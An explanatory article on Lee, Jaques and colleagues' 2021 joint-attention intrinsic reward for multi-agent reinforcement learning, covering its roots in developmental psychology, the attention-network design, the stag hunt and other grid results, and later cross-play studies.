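# Natasha Jaques's work on joint attention in multi-agent reinforcement learning

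## Human joint attention and the difficulty of learning to coordinate

In *Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning* (2021), Dennis Lee, Natasha Jaques and colleagues at Google proposed rewarding artificial agents that share an environment for attending to the same parts of it at the same time. They took the idea from the way infants and caregivers share attention. They posted the paper on arXiv in April, revised it in August, and presented the work at a workshop on social intelligence in humans and robots at that year's ICRA, a large robotics conference.

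### Looking together and knowing it

In the sense that the developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello has defended since the 1990s, joint attention means that two individuals attend to the same thing and each is aware that the other is attending to it too. A parent and a one-year-old who both look at a passing dog may therefore not be in joint attention. Tomasello and Carpenter (2007), in *Shared intentionality*, describe people in joint attention as "knowing together" that they share the experience. They contrast this with the behaviour of chimpanzees, which have a good grasp of what others see. A chimpanzee follows another's gaze, checks back if it finds nothing there, and approaches contested food out of a dominant animal's sight. But the three human-raised juveniles that Tomasello and Carpenter studied hardly ever looked at a person to share interest in something else.

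The difference affects what a child can learn from a caregiver. If an adult points at an opaque bucket without any prior context, the gesture could refer to the bucket's colour, material or contents. During a hiding game, a 14-month-old infers that the hidden object is inside, whereas apes follow the point to the bucket but do not make that inference. Infants of that age also copy an adult's particular actions when the adult makes clear that they are demonstrating, and otherwise tend to reproduce only the result.

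Psychologists have looked for a similar benefit in word learning, where the evidence is less consistent. In an experiment with ten 17-month-olds, Tomasello and Farrar (1986), in *Joint attention and early language*, found that children learned a new word better when the adult named something they were already attending to than when the adult tried to redirect them. Wengman and Forssman (2025), in *Developmental Relationships Between Early Vocabulary Acquisition, Joint Attention and Parental Supportive Behaviors*, followed 70 Swedish children from 10 to 24 months and found no overall effect of joint-attention skills on later vocabulary. Following an adult's gaze and pointing was related to how many words a child later understood, but the relation depended on how supportively the parent behaved.

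Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what researchers count as joint attention. In *Capturing Joint Attention*, Sander, Çetinçelik and colleagues (2026) used two methods to code recordings of 39 mothers playing with their 12-month-olds. One counted moments when both looked at the same object for at least half a second. The other required a bid for attention, a response, and then an acknowledgement of the response. Of 634 occasions on which a mother named a toy, the gaze coding linked 200 to joint attention and the coordinated coding 302, with 116 in common. Both codings improved predictions of the child's vocabulary three months later. The coordinated coding improved them much more, though its advantage was modest on held-out data, where it explained an average of 62 percent of the variation, against 57 percent for the gaze coding. The coordinated coding also included touch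 and speech, so the comparison does not isolate awareness. Still, it suggests that joint attention involves more than overlapping gaze, and the reward in the 2021 paper depends only on overlap.

Kaplan and Hafner (2006), in *The challenges of joint attention*, had warned roboticists about this confusion. They describe pairs of robots that look at the same thing without joint attention, because both turn towards a squeaking toy or both happen to spot a pink ball. In another case, one robot has learned that following its companion's gaze often leads to something interesting, while the companion ignores it. Kaplan and Hafner's standard requires more than mutual awareness. Two robots that look at a toy rabbit, each knowing that the other is looking, do not meet this standard if one wants to play with the rabbit and the other is only attending to its colour.

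Kaplan and Hafner divide joint attention into four skills. An agent must detect where another is attending, for instance by following its gaze, and must direct the other's attention by pointing or speaking. It must coordinate well enough to take turns and switch roles. It must also treat itself and others as having intentions, possibly different ones, so that it can predict others' actions from their goals. Children develop these skills in stages, holding a caregiver's gaze at about three months, pointing to share interest at about twelve, and understanding at about eighteen that different plans can serve the same goal. The robot models of 2006 covered only parts of these skills.

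### Why agents seldom stumble on cooperation

Lee and colleagues' agents have none of this developmental history. They learn by reinforcement learning, which means training an agent by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward over time. At each step the agent receives an observation. Its policy (the rule, here a neural network, by which it chooses its next action) turns the observation into a probability for each available action. The agent acts, the environment changes, and a number comes back as the reward. Training then adjusts the network so that actions which led to more reward than expected become more likely. The quantity to maximize is a discounted sum of rewards,

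$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$ is a little below one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. Nobody tells the agent which actions were right. It begins by acting more or less at random, and it can learn only from rewards that it has actually come across.

Learning gets harder in two ways when several agents learn in the same environment. Each agent's reward depends on what the others do, and the others keep changing as they learn, so behaviour that worked early in training may stop working later. The number of possible joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents. If every agent has seven actions, two agents have 49 combinations at each step, three have $7^3 = 343$, and five have 16,807. Suppose that only one of the 343 joint actions brings a reward. Three agents acting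 at random will hit on it about once in 343 steps, which is tolerable. But if the reward takes two particular joint actions in a row, the chance on any given attempt is one in 117,649, and most useful behaviour takes more than two steps.

The stag hunt, a classic problem in game theory, shows how this affects learning. In Lee and colleagues' version, two agents move about a grid. A berry is worth one point to whoever collects it. A stag is worth five points to each agent, but one must stand next to it while the other steps in to take it. In a simpler version without the grid, each agent chooses stag or berry, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. If the partner hunts with probability $p$, hunting earns $5p$ points on average and a berry earns 1, so hunting is the better choice only when the partner hunts more than one time in five.

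On the grid, a beginner's odds are much worse than that. If each agent, wandering independently, is beside the stag in one step out of twenty, both are there together in only one step out of four hundred, and even then they have to make the right moves. They find berries all the time. So each agent learns that stags are a waste of effort and visits them less, which makes its partner even less likely to hunt successfully. Both settle for berries, although they would earn more by hunting, and every comparison method in the 2021 paper had this result.

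One common remedy is a centralized critic, a network used only in training that judges each agent's actions with knowledge of what all agents did. Lowe and colleagues built their algorithm MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) around the idea in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017). Each agent $i$ has a policy that receives only its own observation, and a critic $Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ that receives the wider state $\mathbf{x}$ and the actions of all $N$ agents. Training moves the critic's output towards

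$$y = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i'(\mathbf{x}', a_1', \dots, a_N'),$$

that is, the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step, which comes from a slowly updated copy of the critic. The policy then shifts towards actions that the critic rates more highly. Once training is over, the agents act without their critics.

In a stag hunt, the same move can earn five points once and nothing the next twenty times, for no reason visible to the learner. A critic that also takes the partner's action as input can tell those cases apart. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains more generally that a critic given every agent's observations and actions learns in a stationary setting, even though all the agents are changing.

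The critic learns only from what the agents have already tried. In MADDPG, agents explore by adding random noise to their own actions, so two agents must still reach the stag by luck before there is a successful hunt to learn from. Lee and colleagues compared their own method with MADDPG as the centralized-critic method. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), MADDPG is no longer widely used because newer methods often perform better, though many of them keep the centralized critic.

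### Rewarding influence

Another approach is to change what the agents are likely to try. An inductive bias is an assumption built into a learner's design or training that makes some solutions easier to find than others. For agents that need to coordinate, this can be an intrinsic reward, which the designer adds to the task's own reward to encourage a kind of behaviour. The designer hopes that this behaviour comes up often on the way to good joint solutions, so that agents get some signal long before they catch their first stag.

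Jaques had already tried one such reward while at the MIT Media Lab. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019), Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues rewarded agents for changing what other agents do. At each step, agent $k$ receives $\alpha e + \beta c$, where $e$ is the task's reward, $c$ is the influence reward, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are their weights.

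To compute $c$, start with the action that $k$ actually took and work out how likely its partner $j$ is to choose each of its own actions in response. Then replace $k$'s action with others that it could have taken in the same situation, work out $j$'s response to each, and average these responses according to how likely $k$ was to act in each way. The average describes what $j$ would do if it took no account of $k$. The influence reward is the gap between the two distributions, summed over all partners:

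$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\big[\,p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j)\;\big\|\;p(a^j \mid s^j)\,\big]$$

Here $s^j$ is the part of the environment that $j$ can see, and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Suppose $j$ heads for the apples with probability 0.9 if $k$ moves and 0.1 if $k$ stands still, and $k$ does each half the time. The average probability that $j$ heads for the apples is then 0.5, and $k$ earns about 0.37 for either action. If $j$ behaves the same way whatever $k$ does, $k$ earns nothing. The expected reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which is how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other.

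Jaques and colleagues tested three versions of the influence reward with groups of five agents in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent cleans a river, and an agent cannot pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when there are fewer nearby, so overpicking ruins the orchard. The basic version took the partners' responses directly from their networks, and influence ran only from agents with the influence reward to agents without it. In the second version, agents sent one another symbols and earned the reward for messages that changed a listener's action. In the third, each agent had its own model of the others, trained to predict their next actions from what it had seen of them, so it no longer needed access to their networks. The table gives the group's total reward at the end of training.

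| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner, no influence reward | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method that penalized unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic version | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a model of the other agents | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat the standard learner in both games, but none beat the earlier method in both, though that method had the advantage of letting agents see one another's rewards. The scores come from the best settings in a search, with five random seeds each. Jaques and colleagues also left out Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because a missing competitor raises the group's total. A control in the basic experiment gives stronger evidence that the influence reward itself helps. Agents that could see the others' actions but earned nothing for influence did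 better than the standard learner and clearly worse than the influence agents.

In a recording of one Cleanup run, the influencing agent moved only when it was going after an apple, so a partner could tell from its movement that there were apples outside the partner's view. In the message experiment, agents whose actions depended more on messages also earned more from the task (a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest), which is consistent with the messages carrying useful information. Jaques and colleagues also built a toy test in which one agent could either eat apples or let another out of a box. The standard learner never opened the box, while the agent with the influence reward opened it in 88 percent of runs.

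The agent in that last result earned its bonus because a partner outside the box behaves differently. The formula doesn't account for whether the partner is better off, so the result isn't evidence of kindness. An agent could also earn the bonus by blocking a doorway, since that changes a partner's next move too. Jaques and colleagues conceded that an agent may influence another in a non-cooperative way, but argued that messages avoid the problem because a listener can ignore them. In the 2021 paper, Lee and colleagues named uncooperative influence as one of two drawbacks of the method.

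The other drawback is the extra computation. Each counterfactual requires an extra pass through a network at every training step, and the number of passes rises with the number of actions and agents. An agent with seven actions and two partners needs 14 predicted responses per step if it considers every action, and all three agents together need 42. The joint-attention reward needs no counterfactuals because it compares attention weights that the agents' networks have already produced when choosing actions.

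## How the agents attend and how they are rewarded for attending together

Rewarding agents for matching attention requires a record of each agent's attention. Lee and colleagues therefore built each agent around an attention map, a set of weights over the grid cells that sum to one and show how much the agent's network draws on each cell. Mott, Zoran and colleagues had designed a similar network for Atari games in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019), so that people could see which parts of the screen an agent was using.

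### One time step through the network

At each step, an agent receives the whole grid, encoded as three numbers per cell for such things as the type and colour of the object there. A convolutional layer passes 64 filters of 3×3 cells over the grid, so the features it computes for each cell also contain some information about the cell's neighbours.

The network then attaches eight fixed numbers to each cell's features to mark its position. They are sines and cosines of the cell's horizontal and vertical coordinates. Without them the agent would lose track of where things are, because a later stage sums information from all the cells, and the order of the cells doesn't affect the sum.

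From these combined features, two further layers compute a key and a value for every cell. The value is the information that the cell can pass on. The key determines how well the cell matches a query, which is the network's current request for information. There are four attention heads, each with its own query, and each head's queries, keys and values are 16 numbers long. To score a cell, a head multiplies its query by the cell's key, number by number, and adds up the products. A function called the softmax turns the scores into weights:

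$$a^i_{x,y} = \frac{\exp(\tilde{a}^i_{x,y})}{\sum_{x',y'} \exp(\tilde{a}^i_{x',y'})}$$

Here $\tilde{a}^i_{x,y}$ is head $i$'s score for the cell at $(x, y)$, and $a^i_{x,y}$ is the resulting weight. If a grid had only three cells, with scores of 2.08, 0 and 0, the exponentials would be about 8, 1 and 1, and the weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Because the weights sum to one, a head can increase one cell's weight only by reducing the weight of others.

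The head then multiplies each cell's value by its weight and adds up the results. The four heads together pass on just 64 numbers, however large the grid. A head that spreads its weights evenly passes on the average of all the cells, in which one stag among dozens of empty cells barely shows up. Mott and colleagues call the sum a severe bottleneck for this reason. In their trained agents, the weights outside the attended areas were very close to zero. Lee and colleagues write that the softmax forces each head to concentrate on a few elements, but the pressure to select comes from combining the softmax with the sum. The softmax alone allows an even spread, since equal scores give equal weights.

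The 64 numbers and the agent's position and direction go into a recurrent network of size 64, called an LSTM (long short-term memory). The LSTM combines them with its state from the previous step, and the final layers turn the new state into a probability for each action.

The recurrent network also supplies the queries. If $h_{t-1}$ is its state after the previous step, a small network $f_Q$ computes the current queries as

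$$Q_t = f_Q(h_{t-1}).$$

The agent's query depends on what has happened so far, and the current grid enters only through the keys and values. Training adjusts this whole computation to increase reward, which is why Lee and colleagues call the attention goal-directed. For example, if an agent has spent several steps closing in on a stag, its state can carry that history, and its next query can direct attention to the stag again. A fixed query would weight a given grid the same way whatever the agent had been doing.

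Mott and colleagues tested how much history-dependent queries matter by training two altered agents on seven Atari games. One had fixed queries, and the other had no queries and weighted each location by the size of its key. Performance dropped significantly on six of the games, and the median score, relative to human players, fell from 541 percent to about 275 percent for both altered agents. The altered agents did better on the seventh game, Seaquest, where enemies arrive in a set pattern. Lee and colleagues ran no such comparison, so the evidence for history-dependent queries comes from agents playing alone. Lee and colleagues note that their tasks do not strictly need a recurrent network, because the agents can see the whole grid, and that they included one mainly to give the attention heads context.

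An attention map also shows what information an agent is using more reliably than it shows why the agent acts. When Mott and colleagues pasted a fish into Seaquest at a place and time where none had appeared in training, the agent attended to it, moved towards it and fired. But they caution that the maps do not fully explain the agent's behaviour. In a recurrent network, an action may depend on something the agent attended to several steps earlier but no longer does.

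Each agent trains its own networks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. A second network of the same design estimates how much reward the agent should expect.

### The joint-attention reward

At every step, Lee and colleagues average an agent's four sets of weights into a single attention map, $A_t^k$ for agent $k$ at step $t$. They compare the maps of two agents with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). It is built from the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in the social influence reward, but measures how far each map lies from the midpoint between the two:

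$$\mathrm{JSD}(A^k \,\|\, A^j) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(A^k \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(A^j \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(A^k + A^j)$$

The result is zero for identical maps and about 0.69 for maps with no overlap at all. The joint-attention reward for a group of $K$ agents adds up the divergences of all pairs and puts a minus sign in front:

$$r_t^{JA} = -\sum_{j=1}^{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{JSD}(A_t^k \,\|\, A_t^j)$$

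All the agents receive the same joint-attention reward, $r_t^{JA}$. Each one learns to maximize the discounted sum of its own task reward plus $\beta r_t^{JA}$, where $\beta$ is a weight.

For an example, take two agents and a grid of three cells. The first agent's map is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the second's is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), so the midpoint is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The first map's divergence from the midpoint is

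$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.45} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.45} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.46 - 0.15 + 0 = 0.31$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The second map gives the same figure, so the JSD is also 0.31. The double sum counts the pair twice, once in each order, and comparing an agent with itself adds nothing. The reward is therefore about −0.62, which becomes −0.0062 at the full weight of 0.01. Agents that kept up this mismatch for a hundred steps would each lose 0.62 points before discounting, which is less than the value of one berry.

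The weight starts at zero and rises steadily to 0.01 over the first 200,000 steps of training. Early on, an agent's attention is mostly noise, so its partners gain little by matching it.

Lee and colleagues rewarded agents for reducing the divergence, instead of training the networks to reduce it directly at every step, so that agents could give up some shared attention now for more task reward later, or the other way round. An agent that attends to a wall in its path while its partner attends to the stag loses a few thousandths of a point per step.

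This choice also makes the effect on attention indirect. PPO treats the reward as a score for earlier actions and does not calculate how different attention weights would have changed it. The joint-attention reward therefore reinforces actions that lead to matching attention maps, such as two agents walking up to the same stag. The attention weights change only through the updates that make those actions more likely.

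The exact measure of divergence seems to matter little. In a game where agents gather at a landmark, Lee and colleagues found no significant difference between JSD, plain Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a version of JSD that ignores cells that receive little attention. They saw similar results in their other games. They kept JSD because it is symmetric and so yields a single reward for the whole group.

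In groups of three or more, a shared reward can penalize agents whose attention matches because another agent's attention differs. If two agents have the map (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and a third has (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the two that agree still receive −1.24 before weighting, entirely because of the third. Lee and colleagues suggest that future versions could compare each agent with the group's median map, or only with the agent whose attention is closest to its own.

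A more basic limitation is that matching maps earn the highest possible reward, whatever the agents attend to. If both agents in the three-cell example have the map (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the midpoint is the same as each map, every logarithm is zero, and the reward is zero, its maximum, even if the third cell is a blank wall. Two agents that spread their attention evenly over the grid also score zero. The formula also ignores distance, so agents attending to neighbouring cells can be penalized as much as agents attending to opposite corners.

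Any preference for useful objects must therefore come from the task reward. An agent that attends mostly to a blank wall learns little about where the stags and berries are, so the task gives it a reason to attend elsewhere. The task reward may not always be enough. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) point out that agents trained together could use an arbitrary spot as a cue for starting a joint action, and their method ties attention to objects.

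### Why matching attention might help agents explore

Agents are kept from hunting stags because two beginners seldom try the right actions at the same moment. Lee and colleagues expect the reward to help, arguing that agents attending to the same stag may have a better chance of acting on it together.

Better timing alone could make the agents meet at the stag much more often. In the earlier example, each agent was beside the stag in one step out of twenty, but both were there together in only one out of four hundred. Suppose shared attention links their movements, so that whenever one is beside the stag, the other is there half the time. They would then be there together in one step out of forty, ten times as often, although neither visits the stag more often. These figures are invented to illustrate the effect.

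Lee and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and it depends on two further assumptions. The first is that agents tend to act on whatever they attend to. This is plausible for these networks because a cell with almost no weight has almost no influence on the current step, but two agents can still attend to the same stag while walking away from it. The second is that the agents both attend to the stag before they have learned what it is worth, though the formula would reward them equally for attending to the same berry. Counting how often the agents attempted joint actions early in training would have tested the hypothesis more directly, but Lee and colleagues report only rewards and examples of attention maps.

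Lee and colleagues also expect the method to cope well with larger groups. Each added agent gives a centralized critic more combinations of actions to learn about, whereas attention maps are easy to pool. They argue that pooling maps from more agents should give a more accurate picture of what matters in the environment, since noise in any one map has less effect. This works if the agents make different mistakes, but agents that train together and are rewarded for agreeing may well make the same ones.

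### What the method needs during training

The formula compares maps cell by cell, so each cell must represent the same place for every agent. This holds in the experiments because all agents see the entire grid. If each agent saw only its own surroundings, the top left cell of one map could represent the same place as the middle cell of another, and matching weights would not show that the agents were attending to the same place. Lee and colleagues added this reliance on full observation to the limitations in the workshop version.

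Training also requires a central process that collects every agent's map at every step and computes the reward. Lee and colleagues describe the training as centralized in their limitations section, but they also list the lack of a centralized critic among the method's main advantages. The two statements are compatible because each agent has its own value network, which does not take the other agents' actions as input, so no network has to learn the value of joint actions. After training, the agents no longer need the reward and can act separately.

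Because the method needs every agent's attention map, it can't be used with many partners that an agent might meet outside the laboratory. A person has no attention map to read, and another company's robot may not share its own. Lee and colleagues mention autonomous driving and household robots as cases where centralized training does not apply. They suggest improving methods for inferring human attention, then training agents to maintain joint attention with people.

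### How far this is joint attention

In their introduction, Lee and colleagues describe joint attention as working out where another agent's attention is and deliberately aligning one's own with it. Their agents are not built to do either. The policy receives the grid, the agent's own position and direction, and its memory state. A partner's attention map affects the reward in training but is never an input, so an agent cannot see whether the two maps match. It can see where its partner is on the grid and might pick up hints from its movements, but the training does not require it to infer attention from them. The design therefore leaves out even the first of Kaplan and Hafner's four skills, detecting where another is attending.

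Some philosophers think that tracking each other's attention is not enough for joint attention. In *Is joint attention an essentially communicative relation?* (2026), Laing imagines John and Jane in a lecture theatre, watching a dog play outside. Jane quietly tracks John's attention, John notices and quietly tracks hers, and Jane notices that too. In a contrasting case, Jane catches John's eye, John nods towards the dog, and they smile at each other. Laing counts only the second case as joint attention, because only there is the shared focus out in the open between them. On Laing's account, this openness comes from a minimal form of communication that rests on people's ability to capture and direct one another's attention. Lee and colleagues' agents lack even the mutual tracking in the first case, since neither tracks the other's attention.

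Lee and colleagues concede that their mechanism is "not directly equivalent to human joint attention". They defend the comparison by pointing out that the network filters out irrelevant details, as human selective attention does, and that the agent's goals and history direct its attention. These similarities are between one agent's attention and one person's, so they do not bear on what makes attention joint.

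Two later studies instead trained agents to model attention. They draw on attention schema theory, which proposes that the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention and uses the same mechanism to understand other people's. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) gave agents a recurrent module that learned to predict the output of their own attention and could switch parts of that attention off. They compared it with four other arrangements in a game where a team avoids ghosts, and repeated the main comparison in a game where two agents clean a maze. The full attention schema performed best, but Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and the advantage marginal. They did not test whether the module could represent another agent's attention, which they left to later work.

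Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, examined that question more directly. They first trained networks to classify pictures. A receiving network then had to learn to tell genuine records of a sending network's attention from scrambled ones. The table gives the receiving network's accuracy, and guessing would score 50 percent.

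| | Receiver with attention schema | Receiver without |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with attention schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Having a schema helped the receiver somewhat, but its larger effect was to make the sender easier to read. This may be partly because the schema switches off some attention scores, leaving a sparser pattern. In a second task, two networks coloured in a picture over many turns without seeing each other's current choice, and lost reward when they chose the same pixels. Pairs with two schemas earned 2.04 on average, mixed pairs 1.91 and pairs without schemas 1.76. A joint-attention reward would probably hinder the networks in this task, because good partners work on different parts of the picture.

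Lee and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to propose joint attention as a way to facilitate multi-agent coordination. They do not cite a closely related earlier conference paper, *Attention manipulation in reinforcement learning agents* (Corcoll, Makkeh and colleagues, 2019), which studied how one agent can redirect another's attention and described this as a prerequisite for joint attention. In one of its two games, agents mine resources and earn more if they unload them at the same time. In the other, they gather food and defend a fort. An agent's partner received a signal when the agent filled its basket or saw an enemy. Pairs with the signal unloaded together more often in the first game, and in the second they learned to defeat enemies and collect food earlier in training.

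The environment sent these signals at fixed moments, so the agents learned how to respond to them but not when to send them. The agents also had no attention maps. Corcoll and colleagues measured attention manipulation by how much a signal changed the partner's actions, using the formula from Jaques's social influence reward. Lee and colleagues' claim to be first therefore holds for rewarding agents whose attention maps match, but the broader idea of using part of joint attention to help learning agents coordinate had already been published.

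## What shared attention did for coordination

Lee and colleagues tested the joint-attention reward in three grid games that require coordination. The reward changed what the agents learned in one, helped in another and made no difference in the third.

### The games and the comparison agents

In Meetup, three agents have to gather at one of three landmarks. The target is whichever landmark is closest to the group, so it can change while the agents are on their way. At each step, an agent's reward is how much closer it has moved to the target. When all three stand next to the same landmark, they receive a bonus of 1 and the episode ends.

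ColorGather starts with three coins in each of three colours. All the agents earn a reward for the first coin that anyone collects, and after that for each coin in the colour the group has collected most. A new coin of the same colour replaces each one taken. Collecting a coin of any other colour brings no reward or penalty.

StagHunt is the grid version of the stag hunt described earlier. An agent earns 1 point for a berry, and two agents who hunt a stag together earn 5 points each.

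Lee and colleagues compared their agents with three others. Independent PPO agents each learn separately, using a recurrent network without attention. Attention-only agents have the full attention network but no joint-attention reward. MADDPG agents train with a centralized critic. Every game generates a new layout for each episode. Lee and colleagues paused training every 3,000 episodes to run ten test episodes, and each published curve averages five sets of agents. They give these curves without a table of final scores, so their results are best read as rankings.

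### Results in the three games

The clearest result came from StagHunt, where only the agents with the joint-attention reward learned to hunt stags. All the others collected only berries. In the example Lee and colleagues show, the hunters' attention maps concentrate on the stag and the cells around it, while the attention-only agents attend to berries.

In Meetup, agents trained with the reward also learned faster and ended with higher scores than attention-only agents. In one example, the agents without the reward attend to several landmarks, while those with it attend to one another and to the single landmark where they are meeting.

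In ColorGather, the two kinds of agent did equally well. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a penalty for collecting wrong coins, which lets an agent do well by going for the nearest coins, whatever its partners attend to. They saw both kinds of agent do this about 25 percent of the time. The explanation is plausible, and a version of the game with a penalty would have tested it.

Lee and colleagues emphasize that their agents beat MADDPG in all three games. Attention-only agents also beat MADDPG, even though they trained independently and without a centralized critic, so some of the lead comes from the network. Comparing the agents with attention-only agents isolates the effect of the reward, which helped in two of the three games.

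Even this comparison doesn't show why the reward helped. In StagHunt, a bonus for staying close together might also have brought both agents to the stag. Lee and colleagues tried no other intrinsic reward, not even Jaques's earlier influence reward, which they criticize for the computation it requires.

### How strong a rival MADDPG was

Lee and colleagues chose MADDPG because it had outperformed methods that need more compute in a benchmark on navigation tasks like theirs. They ran it without a recurrent network and with the default settings of its published code, but they searched over learning rates, network sizes, reward weights and other settings for their own agents. The missing recurrent network may not matter much, since the agents can see the whole grid, but the difference in tuning could matter.

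MADDPG also tends to do badly in grid games. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks and found that MADDPG did worse than all but one of the others on most tasks. In one of the grid games, Level-Based Foraging, agents can collect a food item only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. On a 15×15 grid with four agents and three items, MADDPG reached a return of 0.17 and independent PPO reached 0.98, though PPO had ten times as many training steps.

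The likely cause is how MADDPG improves its policies. It works out how the critic's rating would change if an action changed slightly, but separate actions such as moving left and moving right can't change slightly. MADDPG therefore replaces them with a smooth approximation, which introduces a bias. Tilbury, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *Revisiting the Gumbel-Softmax in MADDPG*, tried other approximations in nine grid tasks, and the best raised returns by up to 55 percent.

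PPO with a centralized critic would have been a stronger baseline. It might not have changed the comparison much, because Papoudakis and colleagues found that independent learners perform about as well as centralized ones when every agent can see the full environment, as Lee and colleagues' agents can.

The benchmark also suggests that poor tuning was not the only reason agents in StagHunt chose the safer option of collecting berries. In a small matrix game called the climbing game, the best pair of actions gives a reward of 11, but if only one agent picks its part of that pair, the reward can be -30. A safer pair gives 7. The best possible total over 25 rounds is 275. None of the nine algorithms averaged more than 195, and independent PPO got 175, the same total as choosing the safer pair every round.

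### New surroundings with familiar partners

Lee and colleagues also altered the games after training to see how well the agents coped. They filled a tenth of the open space with walls, which the agents had not encountered before. They gave Meetup one landmark or five, varied the number of coins and colours in ColorGather, and removed either the stags or the berries from StagHunt. They ran each method's best trained policy for 30 episodes per altered game.

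Agents with the attention network, with or without the reward, matched or beat plain PPO and MADDPG everywhere except on the grid without stags. There, the joint-attention agents did worse than agents that had only ever learned to collect berries. They did far better than the others on the grid without berries, because no other agents had learned to hunt. Both results follow from what the agents had learned in training, so they reveal little about adaptability. The tests also used only each method's best policy, so they show what each method can achieve rather than what it usually does. Lee and colleagues conclude only that attention and the reward do not harm performance in new environments and may improve it.

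These tests changed the surroundings and never the partner. Every agent still played with the agents it had trained with.

### Unfamiliar partners and the card game

Self-play tests agents with the partners they trained with, and cross-play tests them with partners from a separate training run. The 2021 results are all from self-play. In October 2026, Benintendi and colleagues tested the joint-attention reward in cross-play, using a game they had designed to separate cross-play from self-play.

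Two agents see the same five cards. Each can point at cards for seven steps, then privately picks one, and the pair earns 1 if the picks match and 0 if they don't. Agents that train together can solve this with an arbitrary convention, such as always picking green, while another pair may settle on purple. Both pairs score 1 in self-play, but an agent from one pair scores 0 with an agent from the other. If every training run settles on a card at random, partners from different runs match one time in five.

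Plain PPO agents scored perfectly in self-play and at chance in cross-play. Agents trained with the 2021 reward did the same at all eight weights Benintendi and colleagues tried, which ranged from 0.0003 to 1 and included the original paper's 0.01.

One remedy for arbitrary conventions is other-play, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. It trains each agent to do well with a partner for whom the game's interchangeable parts have been shuffled:

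$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

Here $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two agents' policies, $J$ is their expected return, and $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged. In the card game, a relabelling $\phi$ shuffles the colours and positions. "Always green" scores 1 in ordinary self-play but only 0.2 under this objective, because the card that is green to one agent is usually another colour to the other. Agents therefore have no incentive to learn the rule.

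Other-play works well when something in the game stands out. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two strangers choose among ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average, so both do better by pulling the 0.9 lever. Other-play finds this solution, while nothing in ordinary self-play favors the lower-paying lever. In the card game no card stands out, so other-play removes the bad conventions without providing a replacement, and its agents stayed at chance even with the partners they had trained with.

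A third method failed for much the same reason. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) gave PPO agents an unusually large bonus for keeping their choices random. They proved that, for policies stored as tables, a large enough bonus leads every training run to the same policy, which treats interchangeable options alike. In the card game Hanabi, the large bonus gave close to perfect cross-play. But an agent that treats five cards alike cannot single one out, and Benintendi and colleagues found no size of bonus that raised cross-play above chance in their own card game.

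### Showing agents their partner's attention

Benintendi and colleagues' method, MATE (Mutual Attention for zero-shot TEaming), builds on other-play and gives agents a way to agree on a card during the game.

First, at each step, an agent receives its partner's attention map from the previous step as an extra layer of its input image. Other-play shuffles the two agents' views differently, so the training program translates the map into the receiver's view before passing it on.

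The second is a training loss that ties attention to objects. An object detector marks which cells each relevant object covers. Adding up agent $i$'s attention over those cells gives $p_t^i(e)$, the share of its attention on object $e$ at step $t$. The target, $q_t^j(e)$, describes which objects the partner $j$ attends to now and later in the episode, with less weight for those it turns to later. Training then reduces

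$$-\sum_{e} q_t^j(e)\,\ln p_t^i(e),$$

averaged over both agents and every step of the episode. Suppose the partner attends to the green card now and turns to the red one two steps later. With the discount of 0.9 that Benintendi and colleagues used in the card game, the two cards get weights of 1 and $0.9^2 = 0.81$. After scaling to sum to one, the target is about 0.55 for green and 0.45 for red. The loss changes the attention weights directly, whereas the 2021 reward changes them only through the actions it reinforces.

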